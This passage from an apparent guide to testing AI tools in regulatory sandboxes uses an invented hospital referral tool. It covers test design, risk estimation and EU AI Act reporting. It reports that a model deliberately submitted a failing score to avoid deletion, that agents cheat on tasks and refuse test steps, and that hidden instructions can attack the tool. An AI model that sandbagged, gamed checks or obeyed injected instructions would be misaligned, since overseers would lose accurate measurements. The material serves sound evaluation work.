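The choice of reviewer matters. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which examines whether models' written reasoning is consistent, tried three models as reviewers. One often failed to produce usable output, and the researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 only after many attempts to get satisfactory results. Before relying on a reviewer, testers should try it on transcripts known to contain cheating.

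Testers also need to decide in advance how to count runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the tasks take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. For most purposes, counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, but testers should also report how often it happened.

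The referral tool has little opportunity to cheat while it only marks letters. If it starts booking appointments, it could fit in an urgent patient by cancelling another patient's appointment, and a scoring program that checks only for the new appointment would record a success.

### When testers get less out of the system than its users will

Cheating makes a system look more capable than it is. Testers can also make a system look less capable than it is by failing to bring out what it can do, which is called *under-elicitation*. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a determined user may spend months finding a setup that works better than the testers' setup.

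Misleading test results usually have ordinary causes. Dubois and colleagues describe a hacking test with unexpectedly low scores, where the transcripts showed the agent refusing key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search found only some of these refusals because the models worded them in many ways. A limit on answer length can have an even larger effect. *The Setup Shapes the Score*, a blog post by the evaluation company LayerLens, reports that changing this limit alone moved one model's accuracy by 70 percentage points, because the model ran out of room partway through its solutions.

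A model could also underperform deliberately. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can do this when told to, but found no evidence that they do it spontaneously. IAPS, however, describes a case where a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Testers should count refusals, tool faults and runs that hit a limit separately from real failures, and raise the limits until the score stops improving. They also need a version without safeguards to find out what a malicious user could do with a frontier model. For example, METR received both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

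The testers should run the referral tool with exactly the settings the hospital will use. The company's engineers may offer to help with the setup, and if they raise the scan quality or give the model more time than it will have in practice, the results will be better than the hospital would get.

### When the tested version is not the one in use

The referral tool reached a sensitivity of 93% before the company added the filter against hidden instructions, so nobody has measured the accuracy of the version the hospital would buy.

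Version control means recording everything that can change a mark: the model's exact version, the company's instructions to it, the scanning software, the filters, the threshold and the settings. The reported result applies to that combination. If one part changes, the testers decide which tests to repeat. Rerunning the 2,000 sorted letters costs €40 at the invented price of two cents each. Because the letters are the same, the testers can count the marks lost and gained, as in the noise test. If the company may have kept the letters, the testers need to use the reserve set for an official retest.

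A rented model is harder to control, because its supplier may update it without changing its name. The company should rent a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one. On the day of the launch, the hospital can rerun 300 randomly chosen letters from the test and compare the new marks with the old ones. Even if none of these marks change, the rule of three says that up to 1% of all marks could still change, so this check mainly rules out large changes. If the tool's marks normally vary from run to run, the testers need to know how many usually change.

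### Repeating the test in a second laboratory

A second laboratory can find mistakes that the first repeats in every run, such as a scoring program that misreads an answer. It can test the same version of the system on the same letters with the same reference answers, which is cheap and checks the equipment and the scoring. The results should be almost identical. It can also draw its own sample of letters and have its own specialists sort them. This checks the whole conclusion, but the results will differ more.

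How much they should differ by chance follows from this formula:

largest usual difference = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true sensitivity and n is the number of urgent letters in each laboratory. In 19 out of 20 cases, the difference should be no larger than this. For a tool with a true sensitivity of 93%, and the pass mark from the test plan, the figures are:

| Urgent letters per laboratory | Largest usual difference | Chance that one laboratory passes the tool and the other fails it |
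|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 points | 38% |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 50% |
| 700 | 2.7 points | 33% |

Two laboratories can therefore easily reach opposite verdicts even if neither makes a mistake, so the authority should compare their measurements rather than their verdicts. If each laboratory tests 200 letters, results of 93% and 89% are compatible, but results of 93% and 84% probably mean that something differs between the laboratories. They can then exchange 100 letters to find out whether the difference is in the specialists' answers, the settings or the version of the tool.

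The formula holds only if both laboratories define "urgent" the same way and use the same scoring rules. METR got its three answers from a single set of runs, so two laboratories with different rules on cheating could report very different results without either making a mistake. Hamin and Edelman recommend that each benchmark have standard rules for what agents may use and do.

The second laboratory should not know the first one's result, and it must be free to report a different result. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The second laboratory, like the first, should send its full report directly to the authority.

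Repeating the whole assessment could cost as much as doing it the first time, €126,000 in the invented budget. It makes sense when a wrong verdict could do serious harm or when the result is close to the pass mark. Otherwise, repeating the main test on the same letters is probably enough.

### A checklist for the referral tool

| Check | Result for the referral tool | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
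| Do the test items represent the real task? | Yes, they are a random sample of the hospital's letters | Letter sorting and agents |
| Are the items new to the system? | Probably, but the testers should compare the result with two weeks of fresh letters | Letter sorting and agents |
| Could the system recognise the test? | Hardly, once the files have ordinary names | Mainly agents |
| Has someone reviewed the transcripts for cheating? | Not needed until the tool books appointments | Mainly agents |
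| Did refusals, limits or faults lower the score? | The testers look up every letter without a mark in the logs | Mainly agents, with a quick check for letter sorting |
| Is the tested version the one in use? | No, the company has added a filter since the accuracy test | Letter sorting and agents |
| Did a second laboratory get a compatible result? | Not yet, and it is worth doing because the result is close to the pass mark | Letter sorting and agents, when the stakes are high |

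## Estimating the risk of deployment

A sensitivity of 93% is not enough for the hospital to decide what is best for its patients. The hospital also needs to know how many of them the tool's errors would harm each year, and whether that is more or fewer than today.

### From missed letters to harmed patients

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

serious harms per year = uses × failure rate × share of failures that safeguards miss × share of those that cause serious harm

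For the referral tool, with invented figures, this gives:

| Step | Calculation | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters arrive | – | 5,000 |
| The tool marks them routine | 7% of 5,000 | 350 |
| The clerk leaves the mark as it is | 40% of 350 | 140 delayed patients |
| The delay causes serious harm | 5% of 140 | 7 harmed patients |

The 7% comes from the accuracy test, the 40% comes from the trial with clerks, and the 5% is an assumption. Doctors also have to define "serious harm", for instance as a tumour that surgeons can no longer remove. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of requests by the failure rate in the same way for chatbots, and finds that even the ratios between models change with the definition of failure.

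Both measured shares have sampling errors. Because the calculation multiplies them, it is easiest to combine the errors on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition:

standard error of log(share) = √((1 − share) / number of failures seen)

The tool missed 14 letters, which gives a standard error of √(0.93/14), or 0.26, on the log scale. The clerks missed 20 wrong marks, which gives √(0.60/20), or 0.17. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.26² + 0.17²), or 0.31. The 95% interval is then 7 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.31) to 7 × e^(1.96 × 0.31), or about 4 to 13 harmed patients a year.

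On the degraded letters, the tool missed 14% instead of 7%, which would double the estimate to 14 if every letter were degraded. If one in five letters is degraded, the estimate is about 8.

The total also doesn't show how the risk is distributed among patients. In the fairness test, the tool missed 15% of urgent letters for patients who need an interpreter and 5% for other patients. With 1,000 urgent letters a year from the first group and 4,000 from the second, patients who need an interpreter would account for three of the seven harmed patients but only a fifth of the urgent letters.

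### Comparing the tool with the clerks alone

The hospital's present system also harms patients, so seven harmed patients a year is not in itself a reason to reject the tool. If clerks working without the tool miss 4% of urgent letters, 200 patients face delays, which seriously harm 10 of them at the same 5% rate.

The comparison favours the tool but doesn't prove that it is safer, because the clerks' figure of 10 harmed patients lies well inside the tool's interval of 4 to 13. The clerks' figure is also uncertain. If it came from a review of 500 urgent letters, the interval for the 4% would run from 2.6% to 6.1%, or about 6 to 15 harmed patients. These figures would justify a supervised trial, but not an advertisement that the tool saves three patients a year.

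The comparison also shows a weakness in the test plan. A tool would meet the plan's levels if its true sensitivity were exactly 90% and clerks corrected exactly half of its errors. But that combination would delay 250 patients and harm 12 or 13, which is worse than the clerks alone. If the testers learn the clerks' present miss rate early enough, they can add a joint pass mark that requires the tool's miss rate multiplied by the share of errors clerks leave uncorrected to be below 4%.

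### Testing the assumptions

Treating the two sampling errors as independent is reasonable if the two results came from different letters and different people. Multiplying 7% by 40% requires the stronger assumption that clerks catch the tool's real errors as often as they caught the wrong marks in the trial.

Suppose the scanning software loses the decisive page in 100 of the 350 missed letters, and the page is missing from the clerk's screen too. The clerks catch none of these 100 errors and 60% of the other 250, so 200 patients are delayed, the same number as without the tool. Testers would miss this problem in a trial where the clerks saw complete letters. They should therefore sort the tool's errors by cause and estimate the share that clerks catch for each common cause.

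The 5% rate of serious harm affects the total more than the comparison. At 1%, the estimate falls to between one and two harmed patients a year, and at 10% it rises to 14, but the figure for the clerks alone changes in proportion. The tool keeps its advantage as long as the patients it delays are about as ill as those the clerks delay. If 7.1% of the tool's delayed patients came to serious harm and 5% of the clerks' did, the tool would have no advantage. The testers should have doctors compare the letters the tool misses with those the clerks miss.

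The hospital can replace the assumption with data by reviewing past cases in which patients' urgent letters waited too long. If 5 of 100 such patients came to serious harm, the estimate would still be 5%, but including its sampling error would widen the interval for the tool from 4–13 to about 2–20. The harm figure would then contribute more uncertainty than the two tests combined, so reviewing more old cases would be more useful than testing more letters.

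### Why risk matrices can misrank risks

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating risk. The matrix has categories of frequency along one side and severity along the other, and the colour of each cell shows the level of risk. It is easy to fill in, but it loses information.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that a matrix can put very different risks in the same box. If one category covers 1 to 10 serious harms a year, the referral tool and the clerks alone both fall into it, and the hospital can't tell from the matrix which is safer.

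A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both values are low, and as medium risk if one is high. Now suppose that severe harms are rarer, so that frequency equals 0.75 minus severity:

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Rating in the matrix |
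|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Hazard A carries four times the risk of hazard B but gets the lower rating. Cox found that a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random when severe harms are rare, as in this example. Severe harms are often rare because organisations usually work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked none of the real infections in the wrong order, and a reversal appeared only after they added artificial data points that followed the same pattern. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine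 them.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports randomised experiments with 2,699 people in which a risk matrix did not always work better than plain text. The labels on the scales also affected how well people understood the matrix. A facility can use a matrix to start a discussion, but it should report any numbers it has.

### Asking experts for probabilities

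When nobody has data, as with the 5% at first, testers have to ask experts. A structured procedure reduces the influence of the most senior or most talkative person in the room:

1. The testers define the quantity precisely, such as "the share of patients with an urgent letter who come to serious harm if they wait three months".
2. Each expert privately gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten.
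3. The experts do the same for questions from their field whose answers the testers already know.
4. The testers use the known answers to score the experts, and give more weight to those who score well.

The last two steps come from the "classical model" of expert judgment. Suppose a doctor gives 90% ranges for ten questions with known answers, and only six of the ranges contain the right answer. The doctor is probably overconfident, since someone whose ranges really were 90% reliable would do that badly only about once in 80 tries.

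Checking experts' accuracy is worthwhile. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the classical model. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of these studies. As expected, the advantage shrank when they scored the experts on one set of questions and tested the weights on another.

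Experts can underestimate what an AI model can do and still overestimate how much it helps people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts expected certain biological capabilities between 2030 and 2040, although OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that language models helped novices less than most forecasters had expected in a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed at three core tasks with only the internet, predicting 12% when the actual figure was 7%.

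Testers can update expert estimates as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's estimate as a starting belief and combine it with new data. Suppose the testers give the doctors' estimate of 5% the same weight as data on 100 patients, 5 of them harmed. If the hospital then reviews 60 real cases and finds 6 harmed patients, the new estimate is (5 + 6) / (100 + 60), or 6.9%. The tool's total would rise from 7 to almost 10. The weight of 100 is a judgment, so the testers should also show the result for other weights.

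### Extrapolating rare failures from small samples

The testers can count the tool's ordinary misses directly, but some failures are too rare to appear in 2,000 letters. For chatbots that receive billions of requests, even a one-in-a-million failure matters.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting rare failures before anyone has seen one. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on the thousandth attempt, so each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. The method measures this probability for every request in a test set, takes the ten highest values and extrapolates from them to larger numbers of requests.

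The extrapolation follows a simple pattern. Suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
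| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%.

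Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred problem, but not enough to distinguish 7 harmed patients from 10. The forecasts also assume that future requests resemble those in the test, and the researchers did not study what happens when they don't. Attackers who change their requests after each refusal break this assumption.

Measuring small probabilities of harmful answers can require thousands of runs per request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces this number by a factor of 10 to 20. It alters the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 100 of 500 runs, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to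 give each of those answers. The estimate for the original is 100 / 500 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 runs of the original model, testers would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful answer.

The same study shows that a single run can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. After 10,000 runs per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Harmless-looking rewordings also shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude for some requests. The researchers could predict the worst case among requests they had held back. But they had split the rewordings at random, so many of those requests were probably variants of ones they had already measured, and the risk from entirely new requests is harder to forecast.

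Their method requires the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid building an altered model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They concentrate the runs on half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, but they use the model's internal signals to find them. Testers who have only the interface must rely on repeated runs. They can compare methods with the scoring rule in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

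### Risk models for general-purpose AI

The referral tool does one job in one hospital. Testers can't estimate the risk of a general-purpose model just by multiplying the number of uses by a failure rate, because much of the risk comes from what people choose to do with the model. Testers may find that the model can write malicious software and still not know how many criminals will use it or what damage they will do.

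Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to fill this gap with nine models of different cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, attacks per attacker per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. An invented example shows the principle:

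| | Attackers | Attacks each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | €500,000 | €10 million |
| With AI | 150 | 12 | 3% | €500,000 | €27 million |

The expected damage has almost tripled, although no single factor has doubled. A test of technical skill alone would measure at most the change in the chance of success.

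To estimate how AI changes the factors, the researchers asked experts what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would mean for real attacks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one attack type, discussed their differences and revised their estimates. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other types. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of the total damage.

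In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The decreases in the other two may be partly due to the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. This excluded the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses, and multiplying guesses doesn't turn them into knowledge. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, largely accept this, although several of them helped to build such models. After a workshop with 22 experts, they list these problems among others:

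- Most models treat their factors as independent, which is "rarely justified". A model that writes good malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.
- Accounting for the connections quickly becomes unmanageable. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten factors form 45.
- Nobody can check the predictions against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened.
- Models cover only the scenarios someone thought of, so many of them probably give a lower limit on the total risk.
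- Using language models as experts on the risks of language models is circular.

The objection applies most strongly to using a risk model to show that a risk is below some threshold, because a lower bound can't show that. It applies less to using one to set priorities. Two risk models may give different estimates of the total damage but both show that protecting hospitals' backups would prevent more of it than training staff to recognise phishing. Deciding to release a system without estimating the risk numerically also relies on guesses, and nobody can see or correct them. For a facility that tests frontier AI models, the main benefit of risk modelling is probably learning which uncertain factor changes the result most, so it can design the next test to measure that factor.

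### Three rules for accepting the remaining risk

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't tell the hospital whether seven harmed patients a year is acceptable. It needs a rule, and the common ones can give different answers:

| Rule | Result for the referral tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, such as 10 serious harms a year | The estimate of 7 passes, but the upper end of 13 does not | Somebody has to choose the number |
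| No worse than present practice | 7 is better than 10, but the difference may be chance | Present practice may be bad |
| Reduce the risk as far as reasonable | It depends on what further safeguards would cost | Somebody has to weigh money against harm |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to enforce, but it should be a rate, because a hospital with twice as many letters would have twice as many harms with the same tool. Ten harms a year at this hospital is 2 per 1,000 urgent letters.

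Comparing the tool with current practice avoids holding it to a standard that people don't meet. But an average improvement can leave one group worse off. If clerks working without the tool miss 4% of letters in every group, their errors seriously harm an estimated 2 patients a year who need an interpreter. With the tool, that estimate rises to 3, even though the estimate for all patients falls from 10 to 7. The hospital would have to prevent the increase or justify it to those patients.

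Reducing the risk as far as reasonable means comparing possible safeguards. Suppose a second clerk reads letters that the tool has marked routine, at two minutes per letter and €40 an hour, and finds half of the remaining errors. The invented figures are:

| Safeguard | Extra cost per year | Serious harms prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 43,100 routine-marked letters again | €57,000 | 3.5 | €16,000 |
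| Read only the letters of patients who need an interpreter (at most 5,000) | €6,700 | 1.5 | €4,500 |

Few people would call €4,500 too much to prevent a serious harm. A hospital that skipped the cheaper safeguard would therefore fail this rule, even though the tool already does better than present practice on average. That safeguard would also lower that group's estimate to 1.5, below the present 2. For most products, the authority should probably require that no identifiable group is worse off than now, and then decide which further safeguards are worth their cost.

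### Article 9 of the AI Act and its draft standard

The EU AI Act doesn't specify which of these rules to use. Article 9, *Risk Management System*, requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't define what counts as acceptable. Providers also have to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and test the system before it goes on the market against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand.

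Taken literally, "technically feasible" is stricter than "reasonable". It would be feasible for the company to lower the tool's threshold until it marked nearly every letter urgent. This would almost eliminate missed urgent letters, but the tool would no longer sort anything. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was under negotiation, called the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable and supported amendments to add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final article covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or information. This leaves some room for such a comparison but doesn't explain how to make it.

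The May 2026 draft of the planned European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has sections on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions. The draft was released for public comment, with a German deadline of 11 November 2026 according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the committee still has to address the comments. Meanwhile, an authority can ask a provider to include its acceptance rule in the test plan, next to the pass marks.

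### Running the tool silently beside existing practice

The estimate for the referral tool still depends on old letters and an assumed miss rate for the clerks. The hospital can improve both through silent running, in which the tool marks every new letter but the clerks sort the letters as before, without seeing the marks. This way, the tool's errors don't affect patients.

Ten weeks would provide about 10,000 letters, 1,000 of them urgent, five times as many urgent letters as in the accuracy test. The hospital would see how the tool handles current forms, busy Mondays and network failures. It would also learn how many urgent letters the clerks miss, so it could replace the assumed 4% with a measured rate.

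If the tool marks a letter urgent and the clerk does not, a specialist should read it the same day so that the patient does not wait in the wrong queue, even if this complicates the experiment. At the tool's false alarm rate, this means about ten letters a day, or half an hour of reading. Specialists should also read a random sample of the letters that both the tool and the clerk mark as routine, since errors they share would otherwise go unnoticed.

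Only real use, not silent running, can show how clerks behave once they see the marks and whether the 40% from a one-day trial still holds after three months.

### Supervised trials with real patients

Article 9 allows testing in real-world conditions. If an authority considers authorising such a test within a sandbox, Article 58 requires it to agree specific terms and safeguards with the participants, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights (*Detailed Arrangements For, and Functioning Of, AI Regulatory Sandboxes*). For the referral tool, the safeguards could be:

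- The trial starts with letters from a few clinics and expands only after a review.
- A second clerk, who can't see the tool's marks, reads every letter in the routine queue on the day it arrives, from the original if the scan looks incomplete.
- The hospital tells patients about the trial and lets them ask for ordinary sorting.
- Clerks continue to sort some letters by hand, so that the hospital can switch the tool off at any time.

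The parties should also agree on stopping rules before the trial begins. For example, the hospital could count the urgent letters that both the tool and the first clerk leave in the routine queue, and stop the trial if the count reaches 15 in a batch of 250 urgent letters. At the estimated rate of 2.8%, the expected count is about 7, and a tool that performs as expected would reach 15 in only about one of 200 batches. If the clerks have stopped catching errors altogether, the rate rises to 7%, and the hospital would stop the trial within the first batch about three times out of four.

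A year of letters contains 20 batches, so the rule would interrupt a good tool about one year in ten. This is acceptable because a false alarm means a few days of manual sorting. Other events should stop the trial immediately, such as serious harm to a patient that the tool may have contributed to, an unannounced change to the model, or a day without a second clerk. A doctor at the hospital and the competent authority should each be able to stop the trial without the provider's consent.

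A short trial can show that a tool is dangerous, but it can't prove that a good one is better than the clerks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.8% and 4%, the hospital would need about 3,600 urgent letters sorted with the tool and 3,600 sorted without it. Collecting that many would take this hospital about 17 months, but three hospitals of the same size could do it in six.

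## Reporting the findings and deciding what follows

The referral tool missed three of its four pass marks, but it may still be safer than the clerks working alone. The hospital relies on the facility's test report to decide what to do with the tool, the company relies on it to learn what to repair, and the competent authority relies on it to write its exit report.

### What a usable test report contains

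A reader who wasn't there should be able to learn what the facility tested and how far to trust the results. For the referral tool, with its invented figures, the main entries could be:

| Part of the report | Entry for the referral tool |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 1 for most tests. Version 2, with a filter against hidden instructions, for the last attack tests |
| Operating conditions | About 200 typed or scanned letters a day from this hospital's clinics, with a clerk who sees every mark |
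| Tests run, with results | Sensitivity 93% (interval 88.6% to 95.8%): not met<br>Drop on damaged letters 7 points (2.5 to 11.5): not met<br>Hidden instructions that change a mark, 5 of 100: not met<br>Wrong marks that clerks correct, 60% (46% to 72%): met |
| Tests omitted | Letters from other hospitals; hidden triggers in the rented model |
| Failures found | The tool misses 15% of urgent letters for patients who need an interpreter and 5% for others |
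| Fixes | The filter stopped all 300 known attacks but not all new ones |
| Residual risk | About 7 seriously harmed patients a year (4 to 13), compared with about 10 for clerks alone |
| Limits | Nobody has measured the accuracy of version 2. The share of delayed patients who come to serious harm is an assumption |

Companies tend to quote the most flattering line, so each result should make sense on its own. "The tool is 93% accurate" mislabels sensitivity as accuracy and omits which letters were tested, which version was used and how uncertain the result is. A safer sentence is "Version 1 found 186 of 200 urgent letters from this hospital's archive, too few to meet the pass mark." Any pass marks the tool missed should be listed on the first page, because many readers will stop there.

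### Refuse, collect more data or allow a restricted trial

The accuracy result is inconclusive. If the tool had found only 160 of the 200 urgent letters, the interval would run from 74% to 85%, and the hospital could refuse it without further tests. With the actual result, the hospital has three options:

| Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the tool | No patient depends on a tool that failed its test | If the estimates are right, clerks alone seriously harm about three more patients a year |
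| Collect more data | With 700 urgent letters, a tool with a true sensitivity of 93% has a 79% chance of passing | Specialists have to sort 7,000 letters for €70,000, and the other two failures remain |
| Allow a restricted trial | The hospital learns how clerks behave when they use the tool every day | A second clerk has to read the whole routine queue, so the hospital saves little time |

Waiting for more data would do patients little harm. The hospital receives 7,000 letters in seven weeks. If the tool prevents three serious harms a year, a seven-week delay would result in about 0.4 additional serious harms on average.

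But testing the present version again would waste most of the money. The company still has to make the tool cope with damaged letters and hidden instructions, and each repair creates a new version. It should repair the tool first. The new version can then run silently beside the clerks for seven weeks while the specialists sort the letters. The report's conclusion could read:

> The tool did not meet its pass marks for sensitivity, damaged letters and hidden instructions, so the hospital should not put it into routine use. After the company repairs it, the facility should test the new version on at least 700 urgent letters. If the new version meets its pass marks, the hospital can begin a trial with a few clinics and a second clerk. If it fails, the hospital should refuse it.

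The pass mark for hidden instructions may be impossible to meet. It allows no changed marks, and in the public competition described earlier, attackers beat all 13 models. For the new version, the authority could set a different pass mark before testing starts, such as a limit on attacks that get past both the tool and the clerk. The report on the old version must still record a failure.

### The legal weight of an exit report

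Under recital 20 of the EU's implementing regulation, in Europalov's copy, leaving a sandbox does not give a provider approval to sell the tool or a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities treat a product with this presumption as lawful until someone shows otherwise. Providers normally get it by following a harmonised European standard.

According to the text of Article 57 on ai-act-law.eu, the company receives an exit report covering the activities, results and lessons, and can request written proof of the activities "successfully carried out in the sandbox". Testers can successfully carry out a test that the tool fails, so a buyer who sees only the proof could mistake it for a certificate. The authority should therefore refer to the exit report in the proof.

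The company can use both documents in its *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. Notified bodies, which are outside organisations that assess certain products before sale, and market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, must take the documents "positively into account". The aim is to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

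The Act doesn't explain what "positively" means when the results are bad. A failed test can hardly count as evidence of compliance. A sensible reading is that a notified body should give credit for sound work, for instance by accepting the sorted letters and test records instead of asking the company to start again.

An exit report also covers only part of the law. According to Bundesnetzagentur's final report on the German pilot, the exit report confirms that the company has dealt with the subset of requirements the project considered. In its press release, Bundesnetzagentur says it expects the documents to help companies write their technical documentation and perhaps to speed up the assessment significantly. The pilot could not test this because it only simulated a sandbox.

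### Publication and confidentiality

Paragraph 8 of *Article 57* allows an exit report to be published only if the authority and the provider both explicitly agree. The Commission and the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, also need the provider's agreement to read it.

Companies might stay away without this protection. Confidentiality particularly concerned the companies in the German pilot, and Bundesnetzagentur recommends agreeing on precise terms in advance, in writing if necessary. But a provider can use its veto to hide a bad result. If ten companies have their tools tested, five fail and only the successful ones agree to publication, the public sees only the five successful results.

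An authority can reduce this problem by asking, before anyone knows the results, for consent to publish a short summary. The German report recommends attaching a publishable summary to every exit report. For the referral tool, the summary could include the version, pass marks, results and residual risk, but leave out the patients' letters and the wording of successful attacks. The hospital needs the full report and can make receiving it a condition of purchase.

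After seeing how one company solved a problem, the authority's staff may have to advise a competitor with the same problem. Confidentiality rules do not settle what the authority may do with the knowledge it has gained, and the German pilot left open how staff can advise the competitor without distorting competition.

### When results expire

The tool, its users and the letters can all change after the report is finished. The hospital and the company should agree in advance which changes call for a new test:

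| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model, instructions, filter or scanning software | The sorted letters and the attacks, with a comparison of old and new marks |
| Another hospital or department starts using the tool | The accuracy test, on its own letters |
| The share of letters marked urgent moves more than two points from 13.8% in a month | A specialist's check of recent letters, to find the cause |
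| Clerks overrule fewer marks or spend less time on each letter | The trial with wrong marks |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | The attack test |
| A delayed patient comes to serious harm | Every test related to the cause |
| A year has passed | The main tests, on fresh letters |

The size of a software change is a poor guide to its importance. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) discusses DeepX AI, a tool that sorts skin lesions by cancer risk. The tool's makers explored whether clinicians could gradually confirm fewer of its results. The model would stay the same, but errors that clinicians now catch could reach patients. Additions that are harmless separately can also create a risk together. Workshop participants thought a weight-loss assistant became more like a medical device once it combined blood results, a long-term memory and personal advice.

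*Drift* is a gradual, unintended change in performance or inputs. Octopath, which examines tissue images for signs of cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week, which the report attributes to changes in the patient population. The MHRA recommends thresholds based on clinical importance as well as statistics, because a change can be detectable without mattering to patients.

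The earlier risk calculation provides such a threshold for the referral tool. For each percentage point of sensitivity lost, the tool misses 50 more letters a year. The clerks overlook 20 of these, and one more patient is seriously harmed. At a sensitivity of 90%, about 10 patients a year would be seriously harmed with the tool in use, as many as when the clerks work alone.

Detecting a fall from 93% to 90% is harder. If specialists sort 1,000 letters each quarter, about 100 of them urgent, the measured sensitivity can differ from the true one by five points through chance. These checks would cost €40,000 a year and usually miss the fall in any single quarter, so the hospital also needs the cheaper warning signs in the table and should combine the quarterly results.

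For expected updates, the parties can write a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the permitted changes and the evidence each one requires. The plan for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool for hospital discharge summaries, covers changes to its instructions, reference data and underlying model. If a new version misses a threshold, the update does not go ahead. Daily monitoring uses the same measures, so staff can compare the new version directly with the old one.

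### What sandboxes have achieved so far

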